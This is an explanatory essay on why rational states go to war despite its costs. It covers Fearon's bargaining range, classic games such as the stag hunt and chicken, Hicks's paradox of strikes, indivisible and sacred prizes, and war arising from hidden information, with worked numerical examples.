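# Is war usually a mistake, and does intelligence find a better way?

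## What does it mean to say that war is suboptimal?

War is organised fighting between states, or between armed groups within a state, over something both sides want, such as land, resources or control of a government. It kills people and destroys property, often including some of what the sides are fighting over. Many economists and political scientists study war with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They usually describe war as suboptimal, or inefficient, meaning that another possible outcome would have left every side better off.

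If that is right, it is odd that wars keep happening. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the starting point for much of the later theory, Fearon (1995) sorts the usual explanations into three groups. People, including leaders, may be irrational and neglect the losses war brings. Leaders may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Or leaders who weigh the losses and risks properly may still fight. Fearon focuses on these careful leaders, whose wars are the hardest to explain because they can foresee the waste and have good reason to look for a way to avoid it.

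### Four claims in one

Somebody who says that war is a mistake may be making any of four claims.

1. War is costly: each side loses something by fighting, whoever wins.
2. Some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to the war.
3. Rational sides will reach such a settlement.
4. More intelligent sides will reach it more reliably than less intelligent ones.

Hardly anyone disputes that war is costly, where the cost is what a side loses by fighting, whatever the outcome, measured on the same scale as the thing in dispute. Fearon allows one exception, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Norman Angell famously argued before 1914 that conquest is unprofitable. The costliness of war alone does not show this, because the winner can still gain more than it loses by fighting.

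The claim about settlements compares war with a deal, not with doing nothing. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, opens with a version of this claim from the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator: the side expecting to lose could usually compensate the side expecting to win, and both would gain by avoiding war. Baliga and Sjöström mention disputes over sacred places as a possible exception, since each side may accept nothing short of complete victory. They grant that war is no longer inefficient if there is truly no middle ground.

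Rational sides may fail to reach a good deal even when one exists, because one side may not believe what the other says about its strength or may not trust it to keep its word. The claim that intelligence finds a better way needs its own evidence, because a cleverer negotiator is better at spotting a good deal but may also be better at bluffing.

### Expected value and inefficiency

Suppose two countries, A and B, both want an island that is worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole island, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. Theorists call this model of war a costly lottery. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. In any single war, the winner ends with 85 and the loser with −15. The expected value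 is an average over many such wars, and a country that is indifferent to risk will use it to compare war with a deal.

An outcome is inefficient, or "Pareto-inefficient" after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when another feasible outcome would be better for every side. Suppose two heirs go to court over an estate of 100,000. The judge splits it in half and the lawyers take 10,000 from each heir, leaving each with 40,000. The lawsuit was inefficient because the heirs could have agreed to an equal split at the start and kept 50,000 each. An efficient outcome can still be unfair. If one heir had bullied the other into taking 45,000, both would still have done better than in court.

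Whether war is suboptimal depends heavily on which alternatives count as feasible. A settlement may require each side to tell the truth about how badly it wants to fight, and each may gain by lying. Baliga and Sjöström describe a bargaining procedure that sometimes ends in war but is still "incentive-efficient", meaning roughly that no other procedure does better for everybody, given the temptation to lie. War still destroys value in their example, but no alternative that the sides could carry out would be better for all of them.

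### Judging a war before it starts and after it ends

If A fights for the island and wins, A ends up with 85 and B with −15. In hindsight, B should have handed the island over without fighting, which would have given A 100 and B 0. Economists call such a war inefficient ex post, meaning judged after the event. Fearon points out that this is true of every war in which both sides suffer losses, however small the losses and however much each side hoped to gain.

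B would not have accepted that deal before the war, though, because it had a 40 percent chance of winning and the gamble was worth 25 to it. So the useful comparison is ex ante, between the gamble and the deals available before anyone knows who will win. On these numbers, a division of 60 to A and 40 to B would have been better for both sides than the 45 and 25 they could expect from fighting. Fearon proves that under broad conditions there is a division that both sides prefer to war.

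The two ways of judging can give different answers when a country wins. A's leaders conclude that they were right to fight because their 85 is more than 60, but they were lucky. If 60 was really on offer, they turned it down for a gamble worth 45 on average. The same arithmetic shows what is missing from a common explanation of war. Historians often say that a war broke out because its leaders expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and A's leaders did expect that, since 45 is more than nothing. Fearon objects that this explains only why war looked better than nothing, and not why the two countries passed up a deal that was better still.

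### Three games

Game theory shows how two sides can each choose sensibly and reach an outcome that neither likes. John Nash proposed equilibrium as the general solution for games in 1951, as Roger Myerson recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Everybody driving on the left is an equilibrium, because a lone driver who switches to the right will crash. Everybody driving on the right is another. An equilibrium can be bad for every player if escaping it would require two players to change their choices together.

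Each table below gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by attacking whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to attack, and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested suspects. In the version in Myerson's *Value of Game Theory* (1992), a suspect who confesses takes one day off his own jail term and adds five to his partner's, so if both confess, each serves four days more than if both had kept quiet.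 The game fits a war in which each side is bent on attacking and knows that the other is too. Both would gain by keeping a promise to hold back, but each would break it. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* treats the prisoner's dilemma as a classic commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it.

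The stag hunt is a game in which two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a hunter who goes for the deer risks getting neither animal if her partner wanders off.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A attacks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a successful surprise attack now brings 2 instead of 5, so each side prefers peace to conquest. Peace is an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (1) than by holding back (0). If A thinks that B will attack with probability q, holding back is worth 3(1 − q) to A and attacking is worth 2(1 − q) + q, so attacking is better once q exceeds one half. The game describes wars that start from fear between sides that both prefer peace. Baliga and Sjöström interpret Hobbes's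 war of every man against every man as this kind of game rather than as a prisoner's dilemma.

Chicken is the game of two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, collision is the worst result for both sides, so a side that is certain the other will stand firm should give way. In two equilibria, one side yields and the other stands firm, and each side prefers the one in which its rival yields. In a third, each stands firm with probability 2/3. They then collide with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of about 1.7, well below the 3 that each would get if both gave way. This can describe real behaviour even if nobody deliberately randomises. Myerson suggests reading such probabilities as a sign that each player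 acts on small private considerations that the other cannot see. Baliga and Sjöström use chicken to model hard bargaining, as when a country sends soldiers into contested territory and expects its rival to back down.

### What "rational" and "intelligent" mean

Game theorists rule out from the start the possibility that sides reach these bad outcomes because they haven't thought hard enough. For Myerson, a player is rational if the player's goals consistently determine what the player does, and intelligent if the player knows at least as much about the game as the social scientist who studies it. He defends these assumptions on the grounds that anyone can explain almost anything by calling the people involved inconsistent or ignorant, so it makes sense to find out first how much one can explain without doing so.

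This complicates the hope that intelligence brings peace. If players in a model go to war even though they are assumed to see everything the theorist sees, more of that kind of intelligence will not stop them. They may still be uncertain about each other, because Myerson's definition lets a player hold private facts. But preventing war then requires changing the game itself: what the sides can find out, what they can enforce, or what they stand to gain.

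In its ordinary, wider sense, intelligence is the ability to predict and to find effective means to one's ends. Someone with more of it might well change the game by inventing a way to check a promise or noticing a trade that everyone else had missed. Intelligence may therefore still find a better way than war, but through what clever agents can build rather than how well they can calculate. In the stag hunt, calculation does not settle which equilibrium the players will reach. Myerson thinks this depends on culture and psychology, such as whether the two suspects see themselves as comrades or rivals.

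Neither word implies kindness or malice. The payoffs in the tables include everything that a side cares about, and a government that values conquest at 5 and peace at 3 will pursue conquest more effectively if it is more intelligent. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) stresses that "winning" means gaining by one's own values, not finishing ahead of the adversary. A perfectly selfish side can therefore want a compromise, and on Schelling's account it often should.

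### From strikes to wars

The argument began with labour disputes. In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) compared the highest wage an employer would pay to avoid a strike of a given length with the longest time union members would strike before accepting a given wage. These two schedules cross at the highest wage that skilful negotiation can win for the union. If both sides know the schedules, they can agree on that wage without a strike. Hicks concluded that most strikes come from "faulty negotiation", particularly from different guesses about how long the workers can last. He wrote that "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible", which resembles the claim that intelligence finds a better way than war.

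He also saw exceptions. A union that never strikes may forget how, so its leaders will sometimes call a strike to keep the threat believable. Leaders who know they have the best deal available may also fail to persuade their members to accept it. This is the reverse of the common complaint about war, that belligerent leaders drag peaceful citizens into it.

The economist John Kennan later stated the difficulty more sharply, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes. If a theory could predict when a strike will happen and how it will end, the two parties could agree on that outcome at once and avoid the strike. A good theory of strikes would therefore seem to eliminate the strikes it explains, which economists call Hicks's paradox. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) traces the attempts to resolve it. Economists had treated strikes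 as mistakes, but in the 1980s they turned to private information, meaning what the firm knows about its profits and the union does not. Chun and colleagues find this explanation weak because a firm that is really short of money could open its books.

Other economists explained strikes without assuming hidden information. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1991) modeled a union that decides each period whether to strike. They found equilibria in which strikes last several periods before the final agreement, although both sides are fully rational and fully informed, and they suggested that the result bears on wars too. So rational sides may not go straight to a better settlement even when one exists, though the model shows only that such strikes can happen. Powell finds explanations of this type unconvincing when the same game also has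 efficient equilibria, because they do not say why the players would settle on a wasteful one.

Schelling held that most conflicts, including strikes and wars, are bargaining situations, in which each side's success depends on what the other chooses and the total to be shared is not fixed. The two sides' interests are wholly opposed only in a war of extermination. A successful strike may be one that never takes place, and he thought something similar could be true of war. This view was less obvious then than it sounds now. In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become British defence minister, told him he had not understood until he read the book that conflict and common interest could both be central to the same situation.

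*Conflict, War, and Redistribution* (Brito and Intriligator, 1985) formally models war as the alternative to a payment. Two countries first choose between consuming and arming, and then either can threaten or use force to take resources from the other. When both are fully informed, resources change hands without fighting. When one country knows more than the other, the less informed one may commit in advance to some chance of war, to keep the other from getting a better deal by bluffing.

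Fearon's contribution was to require that an explanation of war show what stopped the sides from finding a deal that both preferred to fighting. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, fails this test as usually stated. It explains why nothing prevents a state from using force, but not why a state would choose war over a less harmful option. Fearon concluded that only two explanations pass convincingly: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems, where a side can't be trusted to keep a deal. He said that both ideas were already scattered through a huge literature. Researchers at first worked mostly on information. Powell describes the later turn towards commitment as a research "bet", which he and others made partly because some civil wars last for decades, long after each side has learned what the other can do.

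## Why should there be a settlement that both sides prefer to war?

The 60–40 division of the island was one of many deals that both countries would have preferred to war. A expected 45 from fighting and B expected 25, so both would have done better under any peaceful division that gave A between 45 and 75. Theorists call this the bargaining range. Fearon's theorem is that such a range exists whenever war is costly and three assumptions hold.

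### The model

Fearon represents the possible outcomes of a dispute between A and B as points on a scale from 0 to 1. A prefers outcomes closer to 1, and B prefers outcomes closer to 0. For example, x could be the share of a territory that A controls, which leaves B with 1 − x. Each side assigns a value of 1 to having everything and 0 to having nothing.

As in the island example, war is a lottery in which A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it otherwise. A loses an amount cA by fighting and B loses an amount cB, both greater than zero. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

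Suppose for now that neither side minds risk, so a share x is worth exactly x. A prefers a peaceful division to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. Both sides prefer peace when

p − cA < x < p + cB.

The width of this range is (p + cB) − (p − cA) = cA + cB, which is exactly what the two sides would jointly lose by fighting. The odds of victory cancel out, so they affect where the range lies but not how wide it is. The sides have less room for agreement only if the range runs past the end of the scale. For example, if A's chance of winning is smaller than cA, then p − cA is negative and A would rather accept nothing than fight.

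Costs in this model are relative to the prize. A loss of 15 is 0.15 on the scale if the island is worth 100, but 0.75 if the island is worth 20. As Fearon notes, two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense even if a war would do little damage. The range is narrow only when the prize is much larger than the damage.

### Dividing 100 dollars

Fearon illustrates the result with two people who can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole 100. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30 dollars from war and should not accept less in a settlement. Giving each person 30 dollars uses only 60 of the 100, which leaves 40 dollars, the combined cost of war, to divide between them. In whole dollars, every split from 31–69 to 69–31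 gives both more than they expect from fighting.

The even split matches the odds of winning, and any split that does so lies inside the range. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning, it can take 70 dollars in peace, which is what it would win on average in a war, and save the 20 dollars the war would cost it. B gets 30 dollars and also saves 20.

### The proof

Fearon's proof also covers sides that dislike risk. He assumes that each extra slice of the prize is worth no more to a side than the slice before it (weak concavity), so a fraction x of the prize is worth at least x times as much as the whole. For example, half the territory is worth at least half as much as all of it.

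Let ε be a positive number smaller than both costs, and let x be any division within ε of p.

- For A, the division is worth at least x, which is at least p − ε. Because ε is smaller than cA, this is more than p − cA, the value of war to A.
- For B, the division is worth at least 1 − x, which is at least 1 − p − ε. Because ε is smaller than cB, this is more than 1 − p − cB, the value of war to B.

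Both sides therefore prefer every such division to war, which is what the theorem claims.

Dislike of risk widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that each side values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as the whole. Even if war cost nothing, an even chance of winning the whole prize would be worth 0.5 to each side, the same as a certain quarter. Both sides would therefore prefer any division between 25–75 and 75–25 to war.

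### Why "anarchy" and "expected benefits" do not explain war

The model supports Fearon's objection to blaming war on anarchy. The derivation of the bargaining range does not assume a court or a police force, so the range exists under anarchy too. Anarchy could still matter by making a particular deal impossible to enforce, but then one has to show how.

He makes the same complaint about the "security dilemma", in which the weapons one state buys for its own safety make its neighbour less safe. Suppose the neighbour attacks out of fear. If the first state foresaw the attack, it is unclear why it armed instead of seeking a deal. If it did not foresee the attack, the war came from a miscalculation, and one has to explain why the two governments could not correct it by talking.

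The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gave a formal version of the expected-benefits explanation, arguing that war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. In the model, this cannot happen if both sides are risk-neutral and agree on the odds. Let q be the share that A holds now. A gains by fighting only if q is less than p − cA, and B gains only if q is more than p + cB. No q meets both conditions, so at most one side can prefer war to the present division, and the other side can buy it off. If A held 20 of the island's 100, it would prefer war, from which it expects 45. B could hand over 30 more, leaving each side with 50, which is twice the 25 that B expected from fighting.

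*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives an example in which B makes a single offer of territory and A can accept it or fight. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A. If B knows this, it offers A that much and keeps the rest. B's share is then larger than its expected value from war by d, the amount fighting would have destroyed. B therefore prefers making the concession to fighting, however large the concession is.

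### When both sides expect to win

The first of the theorem's three assumptions is that there is one true probability of victory and both sides know that one exists, though they may disagree about what it is. In the 100-dollar example, overconfidence uses up the slack as follows.

| Chance of winning that each side gives itself | Value of war to each | Total needed to match both | Left over from 100 dollars |
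|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 70% | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 100% | 80 | 160 | −60 |

If each side is certain that it will win, each holds out for 80 dollars and no split can satisfy both. Fearon gives this extreme case, and the rows in between follow from the same arithmetic. In general, if A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, they can agree only if p + r − 1 is less than cA + cB. The left side is how far their combined confidence exceeds what is possible, and the right side is the total cost of war. The higher that cost, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still make peace.

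Fearon does not think this defeats the theorem. Two sides that are both certain of winning cannot both be right, and if they are rational they know it. So they should also know that there are divisions both would prefer to war if they knew the true odds. But knowing that such a division exists does not much help a government that thinks it deserves 80 dollars when the other side also asks for 80. Why rational sides would hold different estimates is a separate puzzle.

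### Leaders who like to gamble

Fearon next assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to getting its average result for certain. Suppose instead that two leaders value a share of the prize at its square, so that the whole is worth 1 and half is worth only 0.25. War at even odds and a cost of 0.2 is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each, so both would rather fight than split the prize evenly. An uneven split is worth even less to whoever gets the smaller part, so no division of the prize is better than war for both sides.

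Fearon doubts that many leaders are this fond of risk. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler, who will keep accepting bets even though the expected result is the end of his own state and regime. Most leaders want to keep their territory and power, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. He also warns that whether a leader seems to like risk depends on how the stakes are measured. A leader who dislikes gambling with land might look like a gambler if the same choices were measured in money.

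Even risk-loving states have a better option than war, though. They could toss a coin for the whole prize, which gives each side the same chance of winning as war does, without war's cost of 0.2. The toss is worth 0.5 to each side, and war is worth only 0.3. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out to him that risk-loving states would also prefer a costless lottery to war.

### Thrones and other prizes that cannot be split

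The remaining assumption is that the sides can divide the prize at any point on the scale. If only one side can have it, no available outcome falls within the range from 30 to 70 dollars, and the side that would get nothing would rather fight for an expected 30. But a side with a 10 percent chance of winning would expect 10 − 20 = −10 from fighting and should let the prize go. An indivisible prize is most likely to lead to war when each side has a fair chance of winning and war costs little.

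Fearon grants that this could explain a war between rational states, and suggests a disputed throne as an example. He thinks such cases are rare because states usually have ways of creating something in between:

- One side can pay the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. European princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism.
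- The sides can link the dispute to another one, so that each gives way on the issue that it cares less about.
- They can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars among themselves by allocating construction contracts to families by lottery.

These methods are difficult to carry out in practice. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the candidates alternate, which would have broken too many conventions to work inside Spain. Nationalism has also made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was in the seventeenth century. He concludes that the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the disputed issue.

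### Holy places

Religious disputes are the hardest cases for this view. Hassner argues in *To Halve and to Hold* (2003) that sacred sites, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience the sacred. If people can commune with the divine at a place, a rival's rituals there may be sacrilege, and money does not obviously make up for that. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, he studies the conflict over Jerusalem and the competing Hindu and Muslim claims to Ayodhya in India. The failure to settle the status of Jerusalem's Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, led to the clashes of 2000, and the dispute at Ayodhya led to the destruction of the mosque there in 1992.

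Hassner's own cases also include compromises that reduced conflict, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. Even if a holy place can't be physically divided, control of it can in principle be split by function, with one side running the site and the other controlling access or security. Hayden (2018), in *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, objects that followers of incompatible religions have shared sacred places in many countries and periods, including Hindus and Muslims in India and Christians and Muslims in the former Ottoman lands. Hassner holds that such coexistence works only at small folk sites, where the stakes are low. If he is right, these examples don't show that sharing can work at the sites people are most likely to fight over.

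In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis accepts that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible but denies that holy land is. A shrine has clear boundaries, whereas believers' idea of a holy land is abstract and may not match the ground in dispute. People can therefore keep the idea whole while giving up some of the ground. According to Sosis, successive Israeli governments from 1972 onwards proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there and moved the remaining settlers out. He also writes that Saudi Arabia barred Jews so that they would not defile sacred land, but reluctantly let in Jewish American soldiers during the first Gulf War, with identity tags that read "Protestant B".

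These examples show that people sometimes negotiate over things they call non-negotiable, but not that every such claim is a bluff. Sosis also cites psychological research in which sacred values outweighed economic incentives, and other research in which symbolic concessions such as apologies mattered. If that is right, cash may be the wrong kind of side payment for a shrine, but another kind might still work.

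Goddard (2010) argues that whether a territory can be divided depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. Leaders who tell their followers that all of it is sacred may later be unable to give up any part. She criticizes rational-choice theories for ruling out indivisibility by assumption, when it can be a social reality. She also rejects the idea that religion or ethnicity determines whether a territory can be divided, since leaders can use identity for strategic ends.

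### Is indivisibility really a problem of trust?

Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there is a settlement both sides prefer to war. If they fight, A gets the prize with probability p and B gets it with probability 1 − p, but fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. Their expected payoffs are therefore p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d). If they instead held a lottery with the same odds, their expected payoffs would be p and 1 − p, so both would do better without having to divide the prize.

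A lottery over an indivisible prize may not prevent war, because the loser can still fight. Suppose that two countries toss a coin for a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If going to war is still worth 30 to the loser, it does better to ignore the result and attack. A 50–50 split of a divisible prize is more stable, because as long as the odds of winning a war stay the same, either side would be giving up 50 for 30 by attacking. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway. He therefore classes indivisibility as a commitment problem, and does the same for leaders who like risk. By his count, this leaves two rationalist explanations of war instead of three, hidden information and commitment problems.

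Lecture slides from 2023 on MIT OpenCourseWare still list indivisible goods as a separate cause of war, alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

Powell's argument depends on two conditions. The sides must agree on the odds, since two countries that are each certain of victory will not accept a coin toss. Agreeing to the lottery must also do each side less harm than the war would. Disputes over holy places could still fail this second condition. Believers may regard staking a temple on a coin toss as a betrayal in itself, and a leader who proposed it might not survive in office. If a side would lose more by accepting the lottery than by fighting, the lottery is no improvement even if everyone keeps their word. This gap in the theorem is real but narrow, since, as Sosis points out, most territorial disputes do not involve sacred land at all.

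### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a deal exists but not how to find it. Anyone who knows p, cA and cB can calculate the range of possible deals, but each government may know only its own cost of war and have a rough guess at the rest. The theorem also treats each country as a single decision-maker who bears the whole cost of fighting, which few leaders do.

Even with perfect knowledge, the two sides would still have reason to disagree about how to divide the money. Both prefer every split between 31–69 and 69–31 to war, but within that range each extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. In Powell's example, B keeps everything saved by avoiding war because only B can make an offer. Real governments can refuse an offer, make another or threaten to walk out, and a country that would get 31 dollars could gain another 38 by holding out for 69.

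## Can rational sides fight because each hides what it knows?

Ignorance of a rival's cost of war does not by itself explain war, because a government could ask. If both sides answered honestly about their losses and their armies, they could work out the bargaining range and choose a division inside it. Fearon argues that the sides don't reveal what they know because each also wants a larger share, and it can often get one by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is. Sometimes a government hides its strength instead, because a rival that knew about it could prepare.

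Both motives were at work in July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew Russia had reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria. If that came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he might lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and of public opinion in Britain. So he avoided asking the British directly what they would do and pretended to go along with their proposal for a conference. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger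 warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

### Talk and costly signals

Suppose that B can announce anything it likes, without penalty, before A decides how much to demand. If some announcements led A to demand less than others did, B would make the one that brought the smallest demand, whether or not it was willing to fight. A would then learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that A will make the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases in which A chooses its demand at random), and that the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet.

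A can learn something from B's announcement if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a less determined B would not accept. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that leaders would be punished at home for breaking. A government that is ready to fight has less to fear from a dangerous step than one that is bluffing, so dangerous steps are convincing, and a rational government may run a real risk of war to show that it means what it says. Such signals can make war more likely as well as less likely.

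### What better reasoning can cure

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon distinguishes three possible causes of such a disagreement. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, for example by believing their own speeches about the courage of their soldiers. Analysts on the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts, because war is complicated and people's ability to reason about it is limited. Or each side may know something the other does not.

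Only private information can explain a disagreement between fully rational sides. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should give it the same probability. Robert Aumann added that rational people cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that their rationality and their differing estimates cannot both be common knowledge between them. If A gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning and finds out that an equally rational B gives itself 60, each learns that the other knows something it does not, and both should revise their estimates. The argument assumes that rational people start from the same beliefs and come to differ only because they learn different things.

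Greater intelligence should therefore reduce wars that come from wishful thinking or bad analysis. It does not directly help with private information, because A cannot deduce how many shells B has, however well it reasons. A cleverer government might find out by spying, but if only one side gets better at spying, the disagreement can grow.

Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan illustrates this. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan's far better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and Japan knew much more about its own army reforms than any outsider except its British allies. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the 1903 negotiations, largely because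 it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Most historians think Japan was willing to compromise, but it could not convince the Russians that they were overconfident, because they had no reason to believe what it said about the quality of its forces. Japan could have shown them its plan of attack as proof, but the plan would then have been much less useful.

Bad reasoning can be hard to distinguish from private information. Before the First World War, British leaders were confident because of their country's financial power, and German leaders because of their military technology and strategy. Each side could see the other's advantage, but they disagreed about which would matter more. Baliga and Sjöström suggest treating this disagreement as a case of private information too, in which each government had its own evidence about what decides wars and neither necessarily reasoned badly.

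### When the cost of war is hidden

In the simplest model of war from private information, one side, A, makes a single offer that the other, B, can accept or reject. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side is equally likely to win. A would lose 0.1 by fighting. B would lose either 0.3 or 0.05, and only B knows which. A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B would lose 0.3.

War is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to a high-cost B and 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to a low-cost B. B accepts any offer at least as good as war, so A can offer 0.45, which either kind of B will accept, or 0.2, which only a high-cost B will accept. An offer between the two would be pointless, because it would give a high-cost B more than it needs to accept and a low-cost B would still refuse it.

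| A's offer to B | A's payoff if B's cost is 0.3 (70%) | A's payoff if B's cost is 0.05 (30%) | A's expected payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 (war) | 0.68 | 30% |

A does better with the low offer, even though it knows the offer will lead to war three times in ten. A would make the safe offer only if it thought the chance of a high-cost B was below 37.5 percent. Economists call the low offer screening, because B's response shows which kind of B it is.

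Neither side makes a mistake in this example. The low offer raises A's expected payoff by 0.13 and lowers B's by 0.175 on average, because a high-cost B gets 0.2 when it could have had 0.45. The difference of 0.045 is the expected destruction from war. A low-cost B would like to tell A that its cost is only 0.05, but a high-cost B would say the same to get the better offer. The two sides also agree completely about who would win, so Fearon concludes that Blainey was wrong to think war requires a disagreement about strength.

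Baliga and Sjöström quote a fitting example from Blainey. In January 1778 Joseph of Austria sent troops into Bavaria. He expected that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight, but Frederick did.

War can be avoided here if a mediator makes the offer instead. Suppose the mediator proposes an even split. A gets 0.5, more than the 0.4 it expects from war. B also gets 0.5, more than the 0.2 or 0.45 it expects from war, depending on its cost. Both accept, and the mediator does not need to know B's cost. This works for any odds that both sides know, because a split that matches the odds is better for both than war, whatever their costs.

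Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that a peaceful procedure of this sort always exists when costs are hidden and the odds are known. They also show that any such procedure must give a determined government and a hesitant one the same share on average. If the determined government got more, the hesitant one would copy it, since doing so would carry no risk of war. So a government can gain from being more willing to fight only if there is some chance that it will have to. Fey and Ramsay give Britain and Germany in the 1930s as an example of uncertainty about costs. The British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments, but it did not know how far Hitler would go.

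But A may not want a mediator, because it expects 0.68 from its own offer and would get only 0.5 from the even split. If A can issue an ultimatum, perhaps because its soldiers already hold the territory, it will prefer to do so. Baliga and Sjöström call the ultimatum incentive-efficient because no other procedure would give A more while B can lie about its cost of war and choose to fight. So a hidden cost of war does not make war unavoidable, but the side that chooses the procedure may prefer one that risks war.

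### When strength is hidden

No change of procedure can guarantee peace if B hides its strength and the losses from war are small enough. Baliga and Sjöström credit this result to Bester and Wärneryd (2006) and to Fey and Ramsay. Hiding strength differs from hiding how much B minds its own losses, because B's strength also affects A's prospects on the battlefield. Fey and Ramsay's example is the 1973 war, in which Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but were unsure how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

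Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only B knows which it is, and A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, for a total loss of 0.2. War is then worth 0.7 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one. A's average chance of winning is 0.6, so war is worth 0.5 to A.

Now imagine a procedure that never leads to war.

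1. A strong B must get at least 0.7, or it will fight.
2. A weak B can do whatever a strong B does. Since nobody ever fights, its bluff is safe, so it must also get at least 0.7.
3. That leaves A with at most 0.3. A expects 0.5 from war, so it will fight.

Peace therefore cannot be certain. A will agree to a settlement only if a weak B gets less than a strong B would, and a weak B will accept less only if pretending to be strong carries a real chance of war.

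How large must that chance be? Let a B that claims to be strong get 0.7 in peace but face war with probability w. A weak B that bluffs expects 0.7(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.7 − 0.5w, so it has to get at least that much for being honest. This leaves A with 0.3 + 0.5w when B is weak. When B is strong, A gets 0.3 in peace and 0.1 in war, or 0.3 − 0.2w on average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives A

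0.8(0.3 + 0.5w) + 0.2(0.3 − 0.2w) = 0.3 + 0.36w.

A will take part only if this is at least 0.5, so w must be at least 5/9. B is strong one time in five, so the overall chance of war is 1/9, or about 11 percent, which is the lowest any procedure can achieve. If A instead made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer 0.2, a strong B would refuse, and the chance of war would be 20 percent.

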